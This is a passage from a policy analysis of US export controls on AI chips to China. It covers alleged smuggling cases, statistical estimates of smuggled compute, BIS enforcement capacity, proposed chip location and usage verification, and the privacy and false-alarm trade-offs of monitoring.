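The $2.5 billion is the value of what the Southeast Asian company bought. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers the company ordered for the defendants went there. The company was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) points out that running all the servers would have taken over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. A seller who compared the order with the buyer's electricity supply would have had good reason to question it.

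The other American cases are much smaller. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them through Thailand. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* reports that prosecutors in Florida charged four people living in the United States with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty in a case that Epoch AI associates with about 10,000 chips.

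Few of these allegations have been proved. The best-supported figure is 1,776 H100s, which are covered by a plea agreement in the case of a company called Hao Global and are believed to have reached China.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose rentals to Chinese customers preceded the November 2026 rule, is also suspected of sending chips to China. According to Grunewald, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

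Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said the company had "counted every one". So the evidence that 50,000 chips are missing comes from an audit that the auditor has since revised. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling, but some US officials still suspect that part of its stock went to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that prosecutors had charged neither company as of November 11.

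The official investigation of Megaspeed has been slow. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The inspection evidently did not establish where all the chips were, since the government asked Nvidia for an audit months later. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore has been running its own inquiry since February 2025 into possible false declarations connected to server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*).

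Huang had long insisted that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling, and he said so again in May 2025, a month before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Hao Global plea agreement makes that claim hard to maintain, regardless of what happened to Megaspeed's chips.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its researchers modeled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on. In the other, front companies pose as cloud providers, buy in bulk and divert part of what they receive. The researchers gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies, a range of plausible values, then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation).

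Epoch AI approached the problem from both ends. For chips leaving legal trade, it started with public allegations and adjusted them. In simplified form:

chips smuggled = chips in known cases × share that really arrived ÷ share of smuggling detected

The known cases add up to 282,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers as one H100.) Some allegations may be false or exaggerated. Epoch AI's central assumption is that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of smuggling, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the known H100-equivalents really arrived, the total would be 150,000 ÷ 0.25, or 600,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000.

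The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. The same calculation gives fewer than 190,000 H100-equivalents if investigators found 80 percent of the smuggling, and 1.5 million if they found 10 percent. The estimate also depends on two unproved cases, the servers in the Supermicro indictment and Megaspeed's supposedly missing chips, which together make up 89 percent of the 282,000. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty by assuming that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips went to China.

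Epoch AI estimated the number of chips arriving in China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI, following CNAS, assumed that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, its median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents. The two methods use some of the same news reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

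ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, used CNAS's 2024 figure to estimate smuggling in 2025. The table compares the three estimates, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
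| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The computing power of smuggled chips grew faster than their number because smugglers moved to Nvidia's newer B200s, each about two and a half times as powerful as an H100. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro indictment. Another large case could change the estimates by as much.

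Customs data offer a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently, but it is large enough to be consistent with Epoch AI's estimate.

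A newer allegation could raise the estimates. Two people who know Megaspeed's former chief executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would equal half of Epoch AI's estimate for all smugglers, though it is unclear how many of those chips that estimate already includes.

### What share of China's computing power is smuggled?

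ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The table breaks this estimate down by source.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Chips abroad, used over a network | 1,026,000 | 36% |

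By this count, China has smuggled in about as much computing power as it has legally imported. Smuggled chips make up a sixth of the computing power Chinese companies can use and a quarter of what is physically in China. If Epoch AI's higher figure of 660,000 is right, they make up about a third of the computing power in the country and exceed legal imports by more than 40 percent, but are only about 3 percent of the world's total.

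These shares overstate the importance of smuggling for inference, because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, not memory bandwidth. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. They count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, but at 4 terabytes a second each, they have a combined bandwidth of about 6 million terabytes a second. Even if all 466,000 smuggled chips were B200s, which have 8 terabytes a second each, they would total only 3.7 million terabytes a second. The legal H20s therefore added at least 60 percent more bandwidth than the smuggled chips.

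CNAS's figures for 2024 show the same difference. Smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year (median 10 percent), but 1 to 30 percent of the inference capacity (median 6 percent).

Sales of the H200 have so far done little to replace smuggling. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. That is about half the number implied by Nvidia's reported revenue, and less than a tenth of the number of chips smuggled in by the end of 2025.

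### Did BIS stop enforcing the rule on subsidiaries?

The dispute over subsidiaries began when part of a license requirement moved to another section of the regulations. The requirement, introduced in November 2023, covered supplies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and was originally an end-user control. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into its new worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule.

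Exporters could then reasonably ask whether the older requirement still applied. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the version for less powerful chips was left in place. A company that read the announcement literally might therefore have concluded that a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license for a weaker chip but not for a stronger one.

BIS left the question open for about a year. In May 2026, an anonymous paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" circulated among policy specialists in Washington. On May 31, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the 2023 requirement still applied and that the non-enforcement policy had never covered subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

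Critics read the guidance as an admission of failure. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argued that the department had created a loophole by failing to say whether the requirement was still active. A BIS spokesperson replied that the bureau was "clarifying export license requirements that have been in place since 2023", according to *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026).

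Both sides have a point. The requirement did date from 2023, and the May 2025 announcement did not single out Chinese subsidiaries for relief. But BIS had put the requirement in a rule that it publicly promised not to enforce. The guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centers, a term it did not define, keep using the chips they had. This suggests BIS expected that some had bought chips without the necessary license.

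Nobody has published a count of those chips. One anonymous source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands had gone through the gap, which would be comparable to the total number smuggled by the end of 2025. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter, but that letter would not necessarily have reached every company that builds or resells servers with Nvidia's chips. FDD overstates the evidence when it says the gap clearly gave computing power to firms tied to the Chinese military, because it does not identify any such sale.

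The guidance may have left another gap. In Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, says BIS has not made clear whether it is enforcing a requirement that chip factories such as Taiwan's TSMC investigate their customers. A Chinese company could use a front company to order chips of its own design from such a factory, which would add to China's supply without diverting any Nvidia products.

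### How much can BIS watch?

In July 2026, BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad to cover all dual-use goods, including machine tools, pathogens and AI chips. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The table shows what the bureau had and what it wanted for the next fiscal year.

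| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Kessler also said that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would only slightly more than double the number of positions. Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025. According to GAO, BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but it used much of the recent increase to enforce controls on Russia and to set up an office for the security of technology supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

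The number of chips to watch is far larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. The remaining 18 percent or so is in other countries, where most diversion begins. The world total is roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so these countries hold about 3.6 million, or about 144,000 for each BIS official abroad.

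The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes end-use checks as a critical part of the bureau's work. If each of the 25 officials made two checks a week for 50 weeks, they would complete 2,500 a year. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, so even at that pace it could check about 8 percent of them. The Commerce Department checked a similar share, 6 percent, of licenses for sensitive countries in the early 2000s.

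Counting chips is easier when they are in a few large data centers. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were supposed to be held by a small number of operators, so a team could in principle have visited every site within weeks. More inspectors would help more in such cases than with a dealer who has one server in a warehouse and no license for them to check.

BIS also raised its fines from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the three large settlements Kessler described to Congress involved chipmaking equipment, chip design software, and microelectronics and automotive software, not AI chips. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from three reported deals, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget at the time, which CNAS put at $55 million.

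### Why a small batch is enough for inference

Smuggled chips are sold in batches of very different sizes. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Training a leading model takes many more chips than that in one place. In an analysis of Huawei's production, Epoch AI argued that China's domestic chips were insufficient for frontier training partly because they were divided among many developers. The same applies to smuggled chips that are split among dozens of buyers.

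Getting repairs is another obstacle to training. ChinaTalk doubts that smuggled chips are easy to use in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them. A single failure can interrupt a training run that uses thousands of chips, but if a server running its own copy of a model fails, the operator loses only that copy.

Even a few hundred chips are useful for inference. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. If the chips were H200s, 56 could run three copies of Kimi K3. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in June. With the usual eight chips each, they would hold 576 chips, enough for about 11,500 agents at the 20 agents per chip assumed earlier.

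A buyer who wanted to run 100,000 agents could assemble the 5,000 H200s needed from 20 orders of 250 and keep each lot in a different city. Those 5,000 chips are about 1 percent of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

Small sites are also harder to notice. The servers in the Supermicro case needed over 100 megawatts for about 80,000 chips, or about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the sixteen chips needed for Kimi K3 would use 20 kilowatts, which many ordinary commercial buildings can supply. An order too big for Thailand's data centers should have made a seller suspicious, but a front company's order for two servers looks the same as a hospital's.

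## Can anyone verify what a chip is being used for?

To enforce a control on how people use chips, a regulator has to find out where a chip is, whether it is training a model or running one, and whether the model is doing anything dangerous. Each of these is harder to find out than the one before. Engineers can already locate some chips to within tens of miles, and a cooperative cloud company can often recognize a training run from its own records. But a regulator can't tell from any measurement of a chip whether a model's answer will help an attacker, because that depends on who reads the answer and why.

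### Finding a chip by signal delay

In the 1990s, American officials had to visit a computer to confirm where it was. A chip with an internet connection can answer a signal instead. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number proves that the reply is new. The server also times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so:

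maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip meant to be in Kuala Lumpur answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 500 kilometers from the server, so it can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. A slow reply proves less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that locating chips by signal delay is harder to falsify than satellite positioning (GPS). Signal delay is much less precise than GPS, but precise enough to help enforce export controls. IAPS thinks a version that needs only new software is feasible and relatively cheap. It recommends combining location checks with a central registry of chips, since a location is useful only if officials know where the chip ought to be.

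Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of checks: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and ping-based checks. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers, reports that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them.

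CSET still considers ping-based checks seriously limited. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Twenty miles changes the round-trip time by only a third of a millisecond. The checks might therefore fail to distinguish a data center in northern Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia, though they could easily distinguish either from one in Shanghai. Well-resourced adversaries may also be able to fake a chip's location.

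A smuggled chip may not respond to a location check. That would give investigators a lead, but chips also fail to respond when they are broken, in storage or running in a data center with no outside connection. CSET expects location checks to help mainly by producing such leads and by making smuggling more expensive. According to Tavenner's interview, no one can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

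Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. That claim looks weaker now that Nvidia has begun to introduce such tracking, but the point about users still holds. The chips of most concern under the November 2026 remote access rule may be where their owners say they are.

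### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the free tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool combines operating data from the servers with signal delay.

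Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone imported. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports from the chips, and Nvidia supports these reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H200s that BIS has licensed for China are from the older Hopper generation.

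Congress may require some kind of check. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and in November negotiators were considering it for the annual defense bill. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad or change hands there. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to let officials reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

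The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Audits help data centers that stay off the internet for security. But if Commerce accepted audits alone, manufacturers would not have to add anything to their chips, and enforcement would again depend on having enough inspectors. Rehman, a blogger, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or at short notice, so an owner who knew the date could prepare.

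Industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond when reporters asked about it.

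Other evidence favors Foster. Independent experts told reporters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology (Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). The CAIS Action Fund, a group that lobbies for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips and quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop". A prototype doesn't prove that the checks would work on millions of chips in dozens of countries, but the advocates reply that if the government waits for such proof, nobody will ever deploy the checks widely enough to provide it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS guide co-written by Bruna Avellar, lists checks that officials could introduce in about a year, which would fit the bill's deadline.

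None of this would limit what a chip does. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the 2025 draft excluded consumer hardware and left more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, for later study. Foster wants to go further and, according to Newsroom America, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a system to verify that license before the chip could connect.

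### Is the chip training a model or running one?

A cloud company already has useful evidence of what its customers use chips for. For billing and maintenance, it records how many chips each customer rents and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power they draw. A customer who runs 10,000 linked chips at full power for two months is probably training a large model.

Software can make this judgment automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power draw, network traffic, and how busy each chip's processors and memory were. The researchers tested them on ordinary, undisguised workloads. Nobody has systematically tested them against a customer trying to hide a training run, and accuracy falls when the customer spreads the run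 over several cloud companies.

Those classifiers separated AI training from other computing in general, which is easier than separating training from inference. Inference for a single user is easy to recognize, because it leaves most of the chip's arithmetic units idle. But a chip that is reading long prompts or serving hundreds of users keeps its arithmetic units busy, as it would in training. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to distinguish, because much of that stage of training consists of inference.

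Officials can measure power use from outside the building, but it is a coarser sign of what the chips are doing. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, averaged about 150 kilowatts. Sixteen chips running Kimi K3 would need less than a seventh of that, too little to stand out in a city. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and that no published study measures how often the method raises false alarms.

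### Limiting the links between groups of chips

A manufacturer could also make some uses impractical, so that nobody has to detect them. In a design called a fixed set, chips communicate at full speed within a small group but only slowly with chips outside it. The 2022 US limits, by contrast, counted the speed of every link, including those inside a server.

The slow links would obstruct large training runs. Suppose each group has 64 chips and can exchange one gigabyte a second with chips outside the group. To train a model with a trillion parameters, the groups have to share an adjustment for every parameter after each step. At 16 bits each, the adjustments total two terabytes and would take about 33 minutes to send. Over 100,000 steps, sending data alone would take more than six years. Researchers are developing training methods that require less communication, so the limit would probably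 weaken with time.

The link limit would barely affect inference. With 20 agents on each chip and 48 tokens a second for each agent, a group of 64 chips would produce about 61,000 tokens a second. That is roughly a quarter of a megabyte of text a second, about one four-thousandth of what the link allows. The group could run four copies of Kimi K3 at full speed, and 79 such groups could hold the 5,000 chips needed for 100,000 agents.

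The designers intend this, because most customers buy chips for inference and would not buy one that did it badly. But deploying a model means running inference, so a chip that runs any model that fits in its group at full speed is as useful to a criminal as to a hospital. A regulator could shrink the groups until the largest open models no longer fit, but hospitals would lose those models too, and smaller ones would still run. Link limits could therefore slow the development of new dangerous models, but they could not restrict the use of models that already exist.

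### Counting operations on the chip

A meter inside the chip could restrain inference, because it would count every operation whatever its purpose. Ansari describes three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.
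- A separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, which watches all the instructions and data that enter or leave the AI chip.
- The counters already in Nvidia's H100, which record operations, memory reads and power. This would be the cheapest design but also the weakest, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and not to resist tampering.

A meter that counted only arithmetic would favor inference, as the TPP formula does. Training typically uses about 40 percent of a chip's arithmetic capacity, while generating text for a single user or agent uses about 1 percent of an H200's. An arithmetic allowance that lasted a month in training would last more than three years on a chip running one agent and about two months on a chip running 20. Counting memory reads as well would correct much of this imbalance.

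Even a perfect meter would only ration computing power. Someone would still have to decide which owners deserved a larger allowance, and the meter could not help with that. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

### Proving which model is running

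Attestation is a way for a machine to prove what software it has loaded. When a suitable chip starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of its software and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outside party compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones. The chip can also add a fingerprint of the model's weights, so that any change to the model can be detected. These steps run in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware that is designed to prevent even the machine's owner from altering them.

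With this, a license could require a foreign data center to run only certain models, with certain filters switched on. An inspector could then check compliance every hour from Washington. If the licensed company cooperates, these checks would provide much stronger evidence than a signed promise or a visit.

But in *Beyond Training*, Ansari found that none of the four providers studied offered attested inference through its ordinary service, even though Google sells the underlying equipment and Nvidia documents it for the H100 and B200. Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical alternative, can show, without revealing the weights or the question, that a particular model produced an answer, but producing such proofs for leading models still takes far too much computing power to be practical.

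Attestation works best when the chips' owner wants to prove something. A company that never applied for a license has no reason to produce fingerprints, and officials can't demand them if they don't know it has the chips. A list of approved models also doesn't prevent misuse, because an approved model can write an exploit.

### Why the same request can come from an attacker or a defender

Suppose someone gives a model the source code of a file-sharing program and asks it to find memory errors and write a test that triggers each one. The program's maintainer needs those tests to confirm the flaws and check the repairs, but an attacker could use them as a first step toward breaking in. Similarly, a phone company sorting complaints and a secret police force looking for dissidents can both ask a model to summarize a million messages.

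Telling these people apart requires evidence from outside the chip about who they are, whose computer they are testing and what they do next. More detailed monitoring of the hardware would therefore help only a little. For example, Ansari discusses logging which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle each request, to separate tasks such as writing code from recalling facts. The log might show that a data center was being used to write a lot of code, but not whether the code repaired flaws or exploited them. None of the four providers offers such logs.

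A company that hosts a model can read the requests and check its customers, but it still faces a statistical problem, because harmful uses are rare. Suppose 1 use in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 99 percent of harmful uses (its sensitivity) while wrongly flagging 1 percent of innocent ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of 10 million uses, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 9,999,900 innocent uses, or 99,999. It therefore flags about 1,010 innocent uses for each harmful one. In general:

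innocent flags per harmful flag = f × (1 − b) ÷ (s × b)

Here b is the share of uses that are harmful, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate. The table shows how the ratio changes if sensitivity stays at 99 percent.

| Share of uses that are harmful | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,010 | 101 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

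These rates are illustrative, but the problem arises whenever harmful use is rare. If the company handled 100 million uses a day, the first detector would raise a million flags. If each reviewer could check 200 flags a day, the company would need about 5,000 reviewers.

Cutting false alarms helps far more than raising sensitivity, which is already near its maximum. The company could apply a second test to everything the first one flags. If the second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, the number of false alarms per correct detection would fall from 1,010 to about 10. In practice the mistakes would probably be related, because a security researcher whose work looks enough like an attack to set off the first test is likely to set off the second too.

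The company could also verify the identity and work of most people who ask for exploits, then screen the remaining requests more strictly. Harmful use would be more common among those requests, which is like moving from the first row of the table toward the second. The company could also judge whole accounts rather than single requests, since a serious hacking attempt may take tens of millions of tokens.

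The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. The provider of a hosted model can respond to a flag by refusing one request or asking for identification, which delays an innocent user by a few minutes. A system that switched off the chip would also cut off everyone else using it. With a thousand false alarms for each real one, a hardware mechanism could not safely act on such a detector without human review. If the chip were in another country, the reviewer might also have no legal right to see the request.

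### Privacy

Reading the requests of a data center's customers reveals far more about them than a location check does, because people ask models about their illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished inventions. With the detector in the example, reviewers would have to read roughly a thousand innocent conversations for each harmful one they found.

Providers already keep some of this material. According to Ansari, OpenAI stores its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, though some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Google's cloud service stores prompts and answers for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, regardless of what the model's developer does with its own records.

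A government order to monitor every request would go much further. Ansari argues that it would legally resemble surveillance of communications more than financial reporting. Privacy laws differ by country, and nobody has settled whether they allow monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement. If a clinic in Brazil sends a question to an American company that runs its model in Malaysia, three governments could claim authority over the same conversation.

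Attestation could ease part of this conflict by letting a provider prove that it ran an approved model with its safety filters on, without showing anyone the users' requests. An auditor would learn that the filters were running but not whether they made good decisions. To find that out, somebody would have to look at a sample of real requests.

### How ready are these methods?

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, published two surveys in 2026 of methods for monitoring what a system does, verifying claims about it or enforcing limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April) covers chips and data centers, and *Beyond Training* (September) covers how models are run. Each survey describes 20 methods and rates each one as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative.

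For the April survey, Ansari reviewed the policy and engineering literature from 2022 to 2026, merged overlapping proposals and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The main finding is that the methods an international treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters and limits built into the hardware, are also the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records are ready now, but they don't cover chips that owners keep on their own premises.

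The September survey relies mainly on published documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari rates 15 of the 20 methods as currently deployable, two as near-term, two as requiring research, and one, monitoring power and cost for each request, as speculative. "Deployable" means only that a major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology. The 15 include counting tokens for billing and recording which documents a model cites, neither of which would stop an attack.

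Ansari also rated how well each of the 20 methods would work against 12 kinds of adversary. The table shows the results for the four kinds that matter most here.

| Adversary | Methods rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with a state's resources | 3 |
| State that runs the model itself | 0 |

Providers designed most of these methods to control their own customers, so the methods work best against an ordinary user of a hosted model. A state that runs a model on its own servers can leave out the filters, quotas and logs. Ansari gave 17 of the methods the lowest rating against such a state. The other three were partly useful: attestation, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on how fast a customer can use a service. Those limits help only if the state still depends on somebody else's service.

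The ratings are largely one person's judgment. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the September survey's 20 methods and agreed exactly on five. The second rater judged the other two, signatures on agents' actions and inspection of a model's written reasoning, to be one step less ready. Using those two ratings would reduce the number of deployable methods from 15 to 13. Ansari reports an agreement score of 0.74, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without credit for near misses, the score falls to 0.53. Both scores are imprecise because they are based on only seven methods.

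The second rater checked the readiness ratings but not the ratings of how the methods would fare against each adversary, which are based on reasoning and published evidence rather than trials. The exact counts in the table are therefore uncertain. The zero for states is easier to trust because it follows from who controls the machine.

### The case for building controls into chips

Advocates of hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are controls built into the chip or its firmware, argue that a state would find them harder to remove than software on its own servers, because it can't easily remake a chip that only a few companies know how to manufacture. The controls would also stay with a smuggled chip, so BIS could learn that it had stopped reporting, or let its license expire, without having to find it.

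The CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act does not mandate any particular technology, so manufacturers could start with software. Chips already report their temperature and power use, and advocates say adding a location check to those reports would be a small change. Manufacturers could then build stronger protections into later chips.

Ansari argues that such protections don't need to be unbreakable. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency put seals on nuclear equipment, and a determined government could break them, but not without leaving evidence. If a chip revealed tampering in the same way, officials could cut off the buyer's future supplies. This threat is serious for a company that needs new American chips every year, but weaker for a state that expects to make its own.

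Critics worry that controlling chips remotely is itself a security risk, since an attacker who gained access could disable a hospital's or an army's computers. According to CSIS, the 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act tried to address this by prohibiting any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. This ban would reassure buyers, but it would also rule out the quickest way to stop a dangerous use.

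The strongest mechanisms may also arrive too late. Chips already in use don't have them, and Huawei has no reason to add American controls to its own. If development and deployment together take five and a half to eight years, on-chip meters would become common between mid-2032 and late 2034. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed for a given task to a third each year, a job that takes 5,000 chips today would need only about 12 after five and a half years. The law's exclusion of consumer hardware would then matter more, because that hardware might run some of the work that now requires a data center.

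## What do the controls cost, and who pays?

Export controls on AI chips have four main drawbacks. Chipmakers lose sales, sellers and data centers spend money on compliance, and harmless users go without computing power. Foreign governments and companies also react, for example by buying from rival suppliers or restricting their own exports. Nvidia can easily afford its share of the financial costs, but a small cloud company in Malaysia may not be able to.

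### What Nvidia has lost in China

The clearest measured loss came from the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China. When the US government began requiring a license for it in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it had no other use for. It said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. The table compares these amounts with Nvidia's revenue at the time and with its latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion.

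| Item | Amount | Share of that quarter's revenue | Share of latest quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for unsold H20s and parts, February–April 2025 | $4.5 billion | 10% | 3.9% |
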